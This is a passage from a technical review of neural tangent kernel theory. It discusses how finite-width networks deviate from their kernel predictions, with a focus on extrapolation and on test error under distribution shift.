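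The paper traces part of this bias to the average kernel. In networks near the kernel limit that were trained to fit a quadratic polynomial, the kernel's eigenvalues hardly depended on width. But in narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which take longest to learn. The kernels of trained residual networks showed the same pattern.

Repeated passes over the data can also make networks of different widths behave differently. With 200,000 images used many times, the training loss still differed between the widest networks, although the test loss agreed well. With 50,000 images and half of the labels randomized, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. The paper claims consistency across widths only for a fixed training time, not for runs that get longer as the networks get wider.

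### A kernel for the feature-learning limit

The feature-learning limit can be a kernel predictor too, with a kernel that depends on the training data. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derived such predictors for networks with weight decay. The argument starts from the exact equation for the output. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, as in a ReLU network without biases. Weight decay at rate $\delta$ then adds one term to the equation:

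$$\dot f_t(x)=\sum_j\Theta_t(x,x_j)\big(y_j-f_t(x_j)\big)-\delta\kappa\,f_t(x).$$

When training comes to rest, the left side is zero, and solving for $f$ gives

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta_\infty(x,X)\big(\Theta_\infty+\delta\kappa I\big)^{-1}y.$$

This is ridge regression with the network's *final* kernel, and the initial function no longer appears in it. The formula holds at any width, but the infinite-width theory adds a way to calculate $\Theta_\infty$ without training a network, by simulating the random process that a typical hidden unit follows. Weight decay thus breaks the correspondence with the initial kernel but creates one with the final kernel. Without weight decay, the final function still depends on the whole course of training.

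Lauditi and colleagues checked this on networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the networks' test outputs when training used weight decay, but failed to match them without it. In a comparison across training-set sizes, the adaptive kernels had lower test loss than the fixed ones once there was enough data. For a range of small training sets, the fixed kernel did better because the adaptive ones overfitted.

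A second adaptive kernel describes Bayesian training, which combines weight decay with random noise. Both adaptive kernels reduce to the fixed kernels as the strength of feature learning goes to zero. They take more computation than the NTK, which has an explicit formula, because they have to be found numerically for each training set. The tests so far cover small networks and two-class tasks.

### What is in dispute

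Defenders of the kernel description can reply that the predicted rates do appear under the conditions their theorems assume, which are NTK scaling, a small learning rate and a training set that stays fixed as the width grows. The clean $1/n$ measurements by Dyer and Gur-Ari and by Bahri and colleagues met these conditions. Even in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, lowering the learning rate a thousandfold brought the network's exponent down to 0.204, close to the kernel's 0.213.

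*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) makes the conditions for kernel-like training fully explicit through a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded $\phi$ such as tanh, trained by gradient flow. It assumes fixed biases, pairs of units that cancel at the start so that $f_0=0$, and a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the average initial kernel. With high probability, the squared training error then decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$.

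The width that the proof requires grows roughly as $m^4/\lambda_0^4$. It is between $2.5\times10^{15}$ and $5.4\times10^{15}$ units for 16 training points in 8 dimensions, and it exceeds $10^{16}$ for 32 points in 16 dimensions. Keeping the initial kernel close to its average takes only a few hundred million units, and the rest are needed to bound the kernel's change during training. As with the earlier theorems, these widths reflect loose bounds in the proof, so we can't use them to determine whether a given practical network is close to its kernel. Mosig García and colleagues concede that explicit error bounds for trained networks are still scarce.

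Under the stated conditions, networks approach the kernel prediction as they widen. But convolutional networks trained in the usual way on tens of thousands of images are far from it at the widths people use, and their errors fall faster than the kernel's as the amount of data grows. It is still unclear how much of that advantage is due to finite width and how much to finite step size. On a synthetic task, where each label was the product of two signs hidden in noise, Vyas and colleagues could lower the learning rate until the result stopped changing, and the network still beat both of its kernels. On real images they could not reach that point, and they lacked the compute to repeat the learning curves at several widths with such small steps.

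The rest of the disagreement is about which limit is relevant. Measurements cannot settle this, because a network of a given width belongs to both sequences. The relevant limit depends on the purpose. To use the NTK for error bars on a particular network, one needs the network's distance from the NTK predictor at that width, learning rate and dataset. To predict a larger model's behavior from a smaller one, one needs the sequence along which the model will actually be widened, and if that sequence keeps feature learning constant, the NTK is the wrong limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, takes a middle position, crediting the NTK with explaining why wide networks can fit their training data and how fast they do so, but not how practical networks form data-dependent features.

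## Single test points far from the training data

Most measurements so far used test inputs from the same source as the training data. But someone who relies on a kernel prediction may care about a single unusual input, such as a sensor reading ten times larger than any in the training set. For any fixed input, however unusual, the known bounds imply the usual exponents for how the gap scales with width. The prefactor, however, depends on the input, and in ReLU networks it generally grows with the input's distance from the origin.

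### The exponent at a fixed point

Dyer and Gur-Ari define their correlation functions for arbitrary inputs, so moving an input can change the cluster rule's prefactor but not its power of $n$. For any fixed test input $x$ and training time $t$, the average difference between a network's output and its linearization is therefore at most of order $1/n$.

This is deduced from the bounds, under the same conditions, rather than measured. The rule is still a conjecture for most deep nonlinear networks, including deep ReLU networks whenever the test point differs from the training data.

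In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin derive a more explicit formula for a single network's prediction at a new input $x$. The formula is the kernel prediction plus corrections from the random initial kernel and its derivatives, and every correction depends on $x$.

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove a bound for single networks. For every $x$ and every $\delta>0$ there are constants $C$ and $H$ such that, at any width $n$ above $H$, the network's output at $x$ stays within $C/n$ of its linearization's throughout training with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume that the kernel change is of order $1/n$ and that $\phi$ is as smooth as Lee and colleagues require, which excludes ReLU.

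A bound of this kind gives no single width that suffices for all inputs, because $C$ and $H$ come after $x$ in the statement and may depend on it. For example, a gap of $x^2/(n+x^2)$ falls as $1/n$ at every fixed $x$, but at any width $n$ it exceeds $1/2$ for all $x > \sqrt n$.

Theorems that cover many inputs at once restrict the norm of those inputs. The bound of Lee and colleagues holds for inputs of norm at most 1. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same restriction. It bounds the gap between a network and its linearization by a term of order $(\log n)^c/\sqrt n$ at all training times, even with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values.

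Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, argue that the restriction can be lifted for one input at a time. The proof by Lee and colleagues needs the restriction only to keep the length of each hidden layer's vector of values, divided by $\sqrt n$, below a constant $K$. Ziomek and colleagues claim that any finite input meets this condition once the network is wide enough. This step fails as written, because the length of a hidden vector also grows as $\sqrt n$, so the ratio approaches a value that increases with the length of the input. Choosing a larger $K$ for longer inputs repairs the argument, but the prefactor then depends on $x$, as it does in the theorem of Mosig García and colleagues.

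### Moving a test point along a ray

For ReLU networks without biases, we can work out exactly how the gap depends on distance. Since $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for any $c>0$, such a network satisfies

$$f(cx)=c\,f(x),\qquad \nabla_\theta f(cx)=c\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

for any weights and any depth. The linearized network's output is therefore also $c$ times as large at $cx$ as at $x$. The same goes for the kernel entries $\Theta(cx,x_j)$ and hence for the kernel prediction. Training doesn't depend on the test point, so every version of the prediction gap is exactly $c$ times as large at $cx$ as at $x$. The relative gap is the same at both points, and so is the exponent.

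If the gap at $x$ is $A/n^a$, keeping the gap the same size at $cx$ requires $c^{1/a}$ times the width. Suppose 1,000 units are enough at $x$. At a point ten times farther out, a gap of order $1/n$ (between a network and its linearization) requires 10,000 units. A gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ (between a network and the infinite-width mean, with the initial output subtracted) requires 100,000. At a hundred times the distance, the required widths are 100,000 and 10 million.

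The size of the gap depends on the direction of $x$. One example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and two-dimensional inputs. If we subtract its initial output and train its linearization to convergence on a single input $x_1$ of length 1 with label 1, the linearization predicts $\hat\Theta(x,x_1)/\hat\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ at $x$. Expanding this ratio to first order gives its spread around the infinite-width prediction. The table lists the standard deviation of the gap over initializations at width 100.

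| Angle between x and x₁ | Infinite-width prediction at distance 1 | Gap at distance 1 | Gap at distance 10 | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.64 | 0.066 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 28% |
| about 113° | 0 | 0.031 | 0.31 | infinite |

On the ray through the training input, the gap is zero at every distance, because fitting $f(x_1)=1$ also fixes $f(cx_1)=c$. Distance alone therefore doesn't create a gap; the test point must also lie in a different direction from the training input. At about 113° from the training input, the infinite-width prediction is zero but the gap is not, so the relative gap is infinite at any width. Relative error is a poor measure near such directions, even close to the data.

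Kobayashi and colleagues found that direction played a similar role in a toy regression problem. They split the variance of linearized networks into parts. The part due to the random kernel alone varied with the angle to the training points, while the part due to the random initial output varied with the distance to them. On subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the variance terms that involve kernel noise fell as $1/n$.

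Jacot and colleagues compared their trained networks with the limiting Gaussian around the whole unit circle, so the comparison covers every direction in the plane but only one distance from the origin.

### Biases, bounded activations and long training

Biases break the exact proportionality. Giving each hidden unit a trainable bias, with the same initial variance as the weights, is equivalent to appending a constant 1 to the input. Suppose the input is a single number and the network trains on $x=1$ with label 1. The training input becomes $(1,1)$ and a test input $c$ becomes $(c,1)$. As $c$ grows, the angle between them approaches 45°, even though both original inputs are positive. By the 45° row of the table, the infinite-width prediction then approaches $0.45c$, and the typical gap at width 100 approaches $0.046c$. Without the bias, the gap on this ray would be zero. Far from the data,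 the gap is again proportional to distance, but the training label does not determine its slope.

Bounded activations such as tanh behave differently. In a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, no biases and a single number $x$ as input, most units are saturated when $|x|$ is large. Only units with $w_ix$ of order 1 still respond to changes in $w_i$. They make up a fraction of about $1/|x|$ of the units, and each contributes an amount proportional to $|x|$ to its kernel entry with a training input. The average over all units stays bounded, but its variance is of order $|x|/n$. At any fixed $x$ the kernel's spread still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, but the prefactor grows as $\sqrt{|x|}$, so keeping the spread constant as $|x|$ grows requires a width proportional to $|x|$.

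This heuristic count also applies to inputs that move away as the network widens. If $|x|$ grows in proportion to $n$, the number of responsive units stays roughly constant and the kernel entry does not converge. The linearization becomes unreliable even earlier, at $|x|\approx\sqrt n$, because training moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt n$, which at that distance is enough to carry a unit across its whole active range. In a ReLU network without biases, the gap between the network and its linearization can stay constant for inputs whose length grows as $n$, although the relative gap still shrinks.

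The bound from correlation functions applies at a fixed training time, and its constant may grow with that time. For linearized networks trained to convergence, Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the mean and variance of the prediction at a test point are infinite at every finite width. This happens because the prediction contains the inverse of the kernel matrix, which is nearly singular for a few random draws. These draws become extremely rare as the network widens, so a finite sample of networks will usually show an ordinary mean and variance.

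### How networks and their kernels extrapolate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the NTK predictor of a ReLU network with one hidden layer becomes linear far from the origin along any direction $v$. At the point $tv$, its slope differs from a limiting slope by at most order $1/t$. The proof appends the same constant 1 to the input for the bias, and the rate comes from the angle between $(tv,1)$ and $(v,0)$, which shrinks as $1/t$. The theorem would be trivial for networks without biases, because they are exactly linear along every ray from the origin.

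To see whether finite networks behave the same way, they trained ReLU networks with two or four layers and widths of 64, 128 or 512. The targets were quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of 1, 2 or 8 variables, with 20,000 training examples each. They also varied the learning rate, batch size, initialization and training range, for over 2,000 combinations in total. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training region. In more than 96% of cases, the fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means a perfectly straight line.

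This is strong evidence that finite networks extrapolate with the same functional form as their kernels under many training settings. It doesn't show that their predictions agree, because a network and its kernel can both be linear but have different slopes, in which case the gap between them grows in proportion to distance.

Xu and colleagues also found conditions under which the kernel extrapolates correctly. When the target is linear, $2d$ training examples are enough for the one-hidden-layer predictor to equal the target everywhere, provided the inputs are $d$ orthogonal directions and their opposites. They confirmed this with exact kernel calculations on 100 randomly rotated training sets, where the test error was zero up to rounding. Finite networks trained on 10,000 examples also extrapolated linear targets well when the data covered all directions, but often failed when one coordinate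 was fixed at 0.1 or some coordinates were always positive.

The prediction gap grows at a different rate with other activations. With $\phi(z)=z^2$ and no biases, a network with one hidden layer satisfies $f(cx)=c^2f(x)$, and one with three hidden layers satisfies $f(cx)=c^8f(x)$. The gap grows by the same factors. In the experiments with this activation, networks with one hidden layer extrapolated quadratic targets well, but networks with three did not.

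A network can avoid this growth with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such step anywhere in a fully connected ReLU network keeps the infinite-width kernel entry $\Theta(x,x)$ below some constant $B$ for all inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean prediction then satisfies

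$$|f(x)|\le\sqrt{B\;y^{\top}\Theta^{-1}y}$$

at every $x$. (Their stated bound grows only as the square root of the labels, which cannot be right, because the prediction is proportional to the labels.) Without layer normalization, they show that some finite training set leads to unbounded predictions.

The same normalization step also controls the finite-width gap. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the values entering the normalization by $c$. The normalization removes this factor, so the output and its gradients are the same at $cx$ as at $x$. The linearized and infinite-width predictions are also the same at both points, so the absolute gap no longer depends on distance.

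Ziomek and colleagues tested finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three one-dimensional functions. Outside the training range, networks without normalization continued roughly linearly, while normalized networks soon levelled off. On a protein dataset, they trained on proteins with a small surface area and tested on larger ones. Normalization raised $R^2$ on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50 and made almost no difference on the small ones. They note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. A network without normalization would do better if a linear trend continued beyond the data.

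A test point near the origin can also be far from the training data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, moves the whole training set far away in one direction and evaluates the kernel predictor near the origin. This shift matters because the NTK depends on the inputs' lengths and angles, not just on the differences between them. In the limit of a large shift, the predictor for one hidden layer of ReLU units becomes quadratic near the origin instead of linear. The training inputs all point in nearly the same direction, so the kernel matrix becomes singular, and the proof adds a small constant to its diagonal before inverting it. The theorem covers only infinite width, but finite-width corrections contain the same inverse, so their prefactor could be very large here.

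For high-dimensional inputs such as images, similarity between gradients may be more informative than distance. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) expresses what a network learns as a sum of contributions from the training examples' gradients, accumulated over training. It predicts failure at test inputs whose gradients point in directions the training data do not cover. A network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher for printed digits whose gradients more closely resembled those of the training data.

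There appears to be no published measurement of how the gap between finite networks and their kernel predictions scales with width at inputs far from the training data. The $2d$-example setting of Xu and colleagues would suit such a test because the kernel prediction there is the linear target. After subtracting the network's initial output, any difference from that target would be the prediction gap. For a network without biases, measuring at one distance in each direction would be enough.

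## Average test error under a shifted input distribution

People who deploy a network usually care about its average error over many new inputs, not its error at one of them. Even if the gap between a network and its kernel prediction shrinks as $1/n$ at every fixed input, the average over a shifted distribution can shrink more slowly. Take the earlier example of a gap of $x^2/(n+x^2)$, and let the test inputs have density $1/x^2$ for $x\ge1$, so that very large inputs are rare but do occur. The average gap is then

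$$\int_1^\infty\frac1{x^2}\cdot\frac{x^2}{n+x^2}\,dx\approx\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Under the shifted input distribution, the exponent drops from 1 to 1/2. About a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of inputs are larger than $\sqrt n$, and the gap on those inputs is still at least 1/2, so they contribute at least about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ to the average gap.

If no input is more than $c$ times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution, the mean squared gap on test inputs is at most $c$ times its value on inputs from the training distribution, at every width. The width exponent therefore can't get worse, and the prefactor grows at most $c$-fold. This bound applies when the mix of familiar inputs changes, such as when a larger share of photographs are taken at night, but not when the test distribution includes inputs that the training distribution never produces, such as images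 with artificial fog.

Three claims about distribution shift are easy to confuse: that the exponent stays the same, that the prefactor grows, and that the kernel still ranks models correctly. Testing the exponent requires measurements at several widths. A larger gap on shifted inputs at one width suggests a larger prefactor only if the exponent is the same. Rankings can agree at a single width even if the predictions differ a lot.

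### Kernel regression under a shift

Canatar and colleagues calculated the average test error of kernel regression for any fixed kernel and any pair of training and test distributions. They write the target function as a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions $e_k(x)$. Over the training distribution, each eigenfunction has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different eigenfunctions averages to zero. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues $\eta_k$.

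If the target is $\sum_k a_ke_k(x)$, the average prediction after training on $m$ examples still misses a part $\sum_k b_ke_k(x)$, where

$$b_k=\frac{\kappa}{m\eta_k+\kappa}\,a_k,\qquad \kappa=\lambda+\kappa\sum_k\frac{\eta_k}{m\eta_k+\kappa},$$

and $\lambda$ is the ridge constant. None of this depends on the test distribution $\tilde p$, which enters only through the *overlap matrix*

$$O_{kl}=\int\tilde p(x)\,e_k(x)\,e_l(x)\,dx .$$

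Without a shift, $O$ is the identity matrix. A diagonal entry above 1 means that the eigenfunction is larger on test inputs than on training inputs. A nonzero off-diagonal entry means that two eigenfunctions that were uncorrelated in training are correlated in the test data. With label noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ in the training set, their formula for the error can be rearranged into

$$E=\sum_{k,l}b_k\,O_{kl}\,b_l+\frac{\tilde g}{1-g}\Big(\sum_kb_k^2+\varepsilon^2\Big),\qquad \tilde g=m\sum_k\frac{O_{kk}\,\eta_k^2}{(m\eta_k+\kappa)^2},$$

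where $g$ is the same sum as $\tilde g$ with every $O_{kk}$ set to 1. The first term is the error of the average prediction. The rest is variance from the random choice of training examples.

A shift can lower the first term, and so the error, by giving more weight to eigenfunctions the kernel has learned well, or raise it by giving more weight to those it has learned poorly. Suppose the kernel has learned one eigenfunction well and another poorly, with $b_1=0.1$ and $b_2=0.5$. Without a shift, the first term is $0.01+0.25=0.26$. If the test inputs have $O_{11}=1.5$ and $O_{22}=0.5$, with no correlation between the two eigenfunctions, it falls to 0.14. If the two values are swapped, it rises to 0.38.

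Canatar and colleagues tested predictions of error under a shifted input distribution on 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They kept the training distribution uniform and adjusted the probability of each test image, using gradient descent to minimise the predicted error and then gradient ascent to raise it. They compared the predicted learning curves with those of NTK regression and trained ReLU networks of depth 3 and width 2,000, over 35 random trials. Both matched the theory closely, and the error on the favourable test distribution was lower than without a shift.

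A second experiment used a uniform test distribution and a training distribution optimized for 30 examples. The optimized distribution gave more weight to images near the centre of their class. Distributions optimized for small training sets could give higher test error than others when the training set was larger. Networks of width 2,000 again followed the predicted curves.

All the network experiments in the paper's main text use width 2,000, so they cannot determine the exponent relating the gap to width. At that width, a gap of 0.022 is equally consistent with $1/\sqrt n$ and with $45/n$. At width 8,000, the two laws would differ by a factor of two. The shift is also mild in one respect, because the test distribution only reweights the same 1,000 images. The experiments support using the kernel to predict whether a given reweighting will help or hurt a wide network.

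The formula takes the kernel as given, so it doesn't contain the width, but it can still be used for a heuristic argument about the exponent. If the error $E$ depends smoothly on the kernel, the random errors in a finite network's initial kernel shift the average of $E$ by order $1/n$ for any fixed pair of distributions, as in the expansion of $g(\hat\Theta)$ at the start.

Some of the error under a shift does not come from finite width. Canatar and colleagues show this for linear regression with a target that depends on 60 input directions. If the training inputs vary in only 40 of them, the predictor never learns the other 20, however many examples there are. Restricting the training inputs this way can still lower the error when the training set is small, as it did in their example, where the target had much smaller coefficients in the 20 missing directions.

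### Random features: a formula that includes width

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) calculates the error for a random-feature model with one hidden layer of finite width $n$. Only the output weights are trained, so the infinite-width limit is kernel regression with the covariance of the hidden values, not the NTK. The inputs are Gaussian with $d$ components, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. The number of training examples $m$, the width $n$ and the dimension $d$ all grow together at fixed ratios.

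Let $\lambda_i$ now be the variance of the training inputs along their $i$-th principal direction, and $r_i$ the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift *hard* if the total variance does not fall and the ratio $r_i/\lambda_i$ is larger in directions where the training inputs vary less. They call it *easy* if the total variance does not rise and the ratio is larger in directions where the training inputs vary more. Many shifts are neither, because they help in some directions and hurt in others.

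If the total variance of the inputs stays the same, a harder shift never lowers the bias, which is the error of the prediction averaged over random features and training sets. It also never lowers the total error if the label noise is not too large. The variance of the prediction usually rises too, but not always.

The role of width is clearest without a ridge and with more features than examples. The bias then does not depend on $n$ at all, and the formula for the error reduces to

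$$E(n)=E_\infty+A\,\frac{m}{n-m}.$$

For $n$ much larger than $m$, the excess over the infinite-width error is approximately $Am/n$, so the exponent is 1. The exponent is the same with and without a shift, because the shift changes only $E_\infty$ and $A$. The formula is a limit from random matrix theory, and the exponent follows from it by algebra rather than from a fit.

The ratio of the two prefactors also has an explicit form. With $q=d/m$ and equal total variances,

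$$\frac{A_{\rm shifted}}{A_{\rm unshifted}}=\frac{\omega+I^*}{\omega+I},\qquad I=\frac qd\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{q+x\lambda_i},\qquad I^*=\frac qd\sum_i\frac{r_i}{q+x\lambda_i}.$$

Here $\omega$ measures how nonlinear $\phi$ is (it is zero for a linear function and 0.363 for ReLU with inputs of average variance 1), and $x$ is the positive solution of $x(\omega+I)=1$.

For an example of a hard shift, let the training inputs have variance 4 in a fifth of the directions and $1/4$ in the rest, while the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. With ReLU features, twice as many training examples as input components, and label noise of variance 0.1, the equations give $x\approx1.95$, $I\approx0.149$ and $I^*\approx0.417$. The shift therefore multiplies the prefactor by 1.52.

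| Features per example, n/m | Error without shift | Error with shift | Excess over infinite width, no shift | Excess over infinite width, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.664 | 0.249 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.326 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.288 | 0.0025 | 0.0038 |
| infinite | 0.089 | 0.284 | 0 | 0 |

A power law fitted to the first two rows would have an exponent of about 1.37, because the excess is $m/(n-m)$ rather than $m/n$, and the two differ substantially at $n=2m$. The fitted exponent is the same in both columns, so an experiment at modest widths could get the exponent wrong and still correctly find that the shift does not change it.

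The shift raises the infinite-width error by a factor of 3.2, more than it raises the prefactor. Finite width therefore accounts for a smaller share of the error on shifted inputs, although the absolute excess is larger. At ten features per example, the share is 13% on shifted inputs and 24% on unshifted inputs.

The prefactor falls to 0.84 times its unshifted value if the test inputs instead concentrate even more on the strong directions, with variances of about 4.9 and 0.02. If the test inputs are $c$ times as long as the training inputs, the ReLU formula multiplies the squared error by $c^2$. This agrees with the exact result for ReLU networks without biases, whose gap grows in proportion to distance along a ray.

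### More features still help

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that, without a ridge and with $n>m$, adding features never increases the bias or the variance, even under a shift. The bias result requires a condition on the input scales, which holds if the total variances are equal. For hard shifts, adding features also shrinks the difference between shifted and unshifted error. They describe this as greater robustness, which is fair for the difference, but the *ratio* of the two errors in the table rises from 2.0 to 3.2. The ratio rises because the finite-width excess inflates both errors and hides part of the shift's relative effect until it is removed.

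With a ridge, how the error changes with width depends on how the ridge is tuned. When Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned it on unshifted data, the error under a hard shift could rise with width over part of the range. Tuning it on the shifted distribution removed the rise. With infinitely many features, both methods choose the same ridge, as long as the two distributions have equal total variance.

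The same formulas imply that, as $n$ varies above $m$, the shifted error is a linear function of the unshifted error, with a slope equal to the ratio of prefactors. The slope is positive, so if one width beats another on ordinary test data, it also does so on shifted data. For a hard shift, the slope is at least 1. Studies of trained image classifiers have found similar linear relationships, though across different models rather than different widths of one network. In one study that Tripuraneni and colleagues cite, a gain of 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 tended to go with a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a version of the test set with a natural shift.

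Simulations with 512 input components agreed well with the formulas over a wide range of widths, including when the input distribution shifted. This agreement is good evidence that the rate holds at realistic sizes for this model, although Tripuraneni and colleagues did not fit an exponent to the simulated errors.

The $1/n$ correction does not seem to depend on the strong assumption of Gaussian inputs. For a fixed training set and a positive ridge, Kim's correction is of order $1/n$ for any test distribution under which the necessary averages are finite. This requirement excludes cases like the heavy-tailed example above.

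The correction to the test error also involves fluctuations in the kernel between test and training inputs. Their contribution can be larger than the total correction because other terms partly cancel it. When Kim left out the correlations between these fluctuations and those among training inputs, the calculated test error was wrong under all three shifts tested, but the training error was unaffected.

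### What trained features add

Both random-feature results leave out kernel change because the hidden layer never trains. In a trained network, kernel change adds a correction of order $1/n$, whose prefactor depends on the test input. This correction could be much larger for unfamiliar inputs, and no random-feature formula bounds it.

A shift should also make ensembles less effective at reducing the loss gap. Averaging over networks can remove nearly the whole gap when the infinite-width prediction is very accurate. Under a shift, that prediction may stay wrong no matter how many training examples there are, as in the linear regression with 20 missing directions. Averaging then leaves a bias term of order $1/n$ in the gap.

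### Shifted images

*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of artificial fog. The infinite network was a Bayesian classifier based on the covariance $K$, not the NTK predictor. An automatic search chose the finite network's width from 64, 128, 256 and 512, along with its other settings, so each comparison includes one finite network rather than a series of widths.

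The table shows results for convolutional networks without pooling. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted class probabilities and the true label, so lower is better.

| Test images | Accuracy, finite | Accuracy, infinite | Brier score, finite | Brier score, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.2% | 60.9% | 0.605 | 0.519 |
| Fog, level 1 | 61.7% | 59.0% | 0.618 | 0.542 |
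| Fog, level 3 | 48.0% | 44.5% | 0.816 | 0.694 |
| Fog, level 5 | 30.1% | 28.9% | 1.104 | 0.846 |

Whether the gap grows under the shift depends on the measure. The finite network's lead in accuracy rises from 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, then falls to 1.2 as both models approach the 10% accuracy of guessing. Its Brier score is worse than the Bayesian model's, by a margin that triples from 0.086 to 0.258. In heavy fog, the finite network becomes badly overconfident, while the Bayesian model becomes less confident.

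The Bayesian classifier averages over many functions, whereas the finite network is a single function found by gradient descent, so the tripling should not be read as a larger finite-width prefactor. Adlam and colleagues attribute part of the poor calibration to the training method. Testing a finite network trained in the Bayesian way, or an infinite one trained by gradient descent, would separate the effect of width from that of training.

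The kernels' ranking of the two architectures carries over to finite networks for accuracy, but not always for calibration. The convolutional kernel is more accurate than the fully connected one at every level of fog, and the finite networks rank the same way. The convolutional kernel also has the better Brier score at every level, but among the finite networks, the fully connected one scores better at the two heaviest levels. At level 5 its Brier score is 0.975, compared with 1.104 for the convolutional network.

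Adlam and colleagues also evaluated infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies many kinds of corruption at five intensities. Regression with the convolutional kernel had a median accuracy of 65.9% over all corruptions, compared with 56.1% for the fully connected kernel, and the corresponding NTKs were about as robust. They compared these scores with published results for other networks, not with finite versions of the same architectures, so these results don't measure the finite-width gap.

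A more practical test used an infinitely wide network on top of features from a large pretrained network. Its median accuracy on the corrupted images was 81.3%, almost the same as the 81.2% of an ensemble of finite networks on the same features, but its median Brier score was better (0.271 against 0.331). This comparison also did not vary the width of the finite networks.

The earlier test on sideways-shifted images included convolutional networks of two widths, but the networks also differed in weight decay, so the difference in robustness can't be attributed to width.

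No published study appears to fit a width exponent to the gap between trained networks and their kernel predictions on shifted data. The closest is by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained fully connected networks of several widths and depths on 100 MNIST images and measured how much the variance of an ensemble's predictions differed from that of the linearized ensemble. They divided this difference by the part of the variance that comes from the random kernel, which falls as $1/n$, and took the geometric mean over a pool of ordinary test images and images from other datasets, such as pictures of clothing and Japanese characters.

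The ratio stayed bounded as the width grew, so on typical images in the pool the difference in variance falls at least about as fast as $1/n$. This is the best available evidence from trained networks that a shift does not change the exponent, but it is indirect because it concerns the variance of the predictions, not the predictions themselves, and compares trained networks with their linearizations, not with the infinite-width limit. A geometric mean can also hide opposite trends, since it would not change if the ratio grew as $\sqrt n$ on half of the images and fell as $1/\sqrt n$ on the other half.

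Kobayashi and colleagues also used the ensemble variance to detect unfamiliar images, at a single width for each architecture (1,024 units or 256 channels). They scored each ensemble by the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. After training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional ensemble scored 0.516 on house numbers and 0.789 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Its linearized version scored 0.532 and 0.809.

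They repeated the test with three modified ensembles, each of which isolates one source of randomness, such as the initial function or the initial kernel. Apart from ties, the linearized models ranked the four kinds of ensemble in the same order as the trained networks on all six unfamiliar datasets, even though the best kind differed between datasets. The linearized models are therefore a good guide, at these widths, to which ensemble will best detect a given shift, but a single width can't show how quickly their remaining errors shrink.
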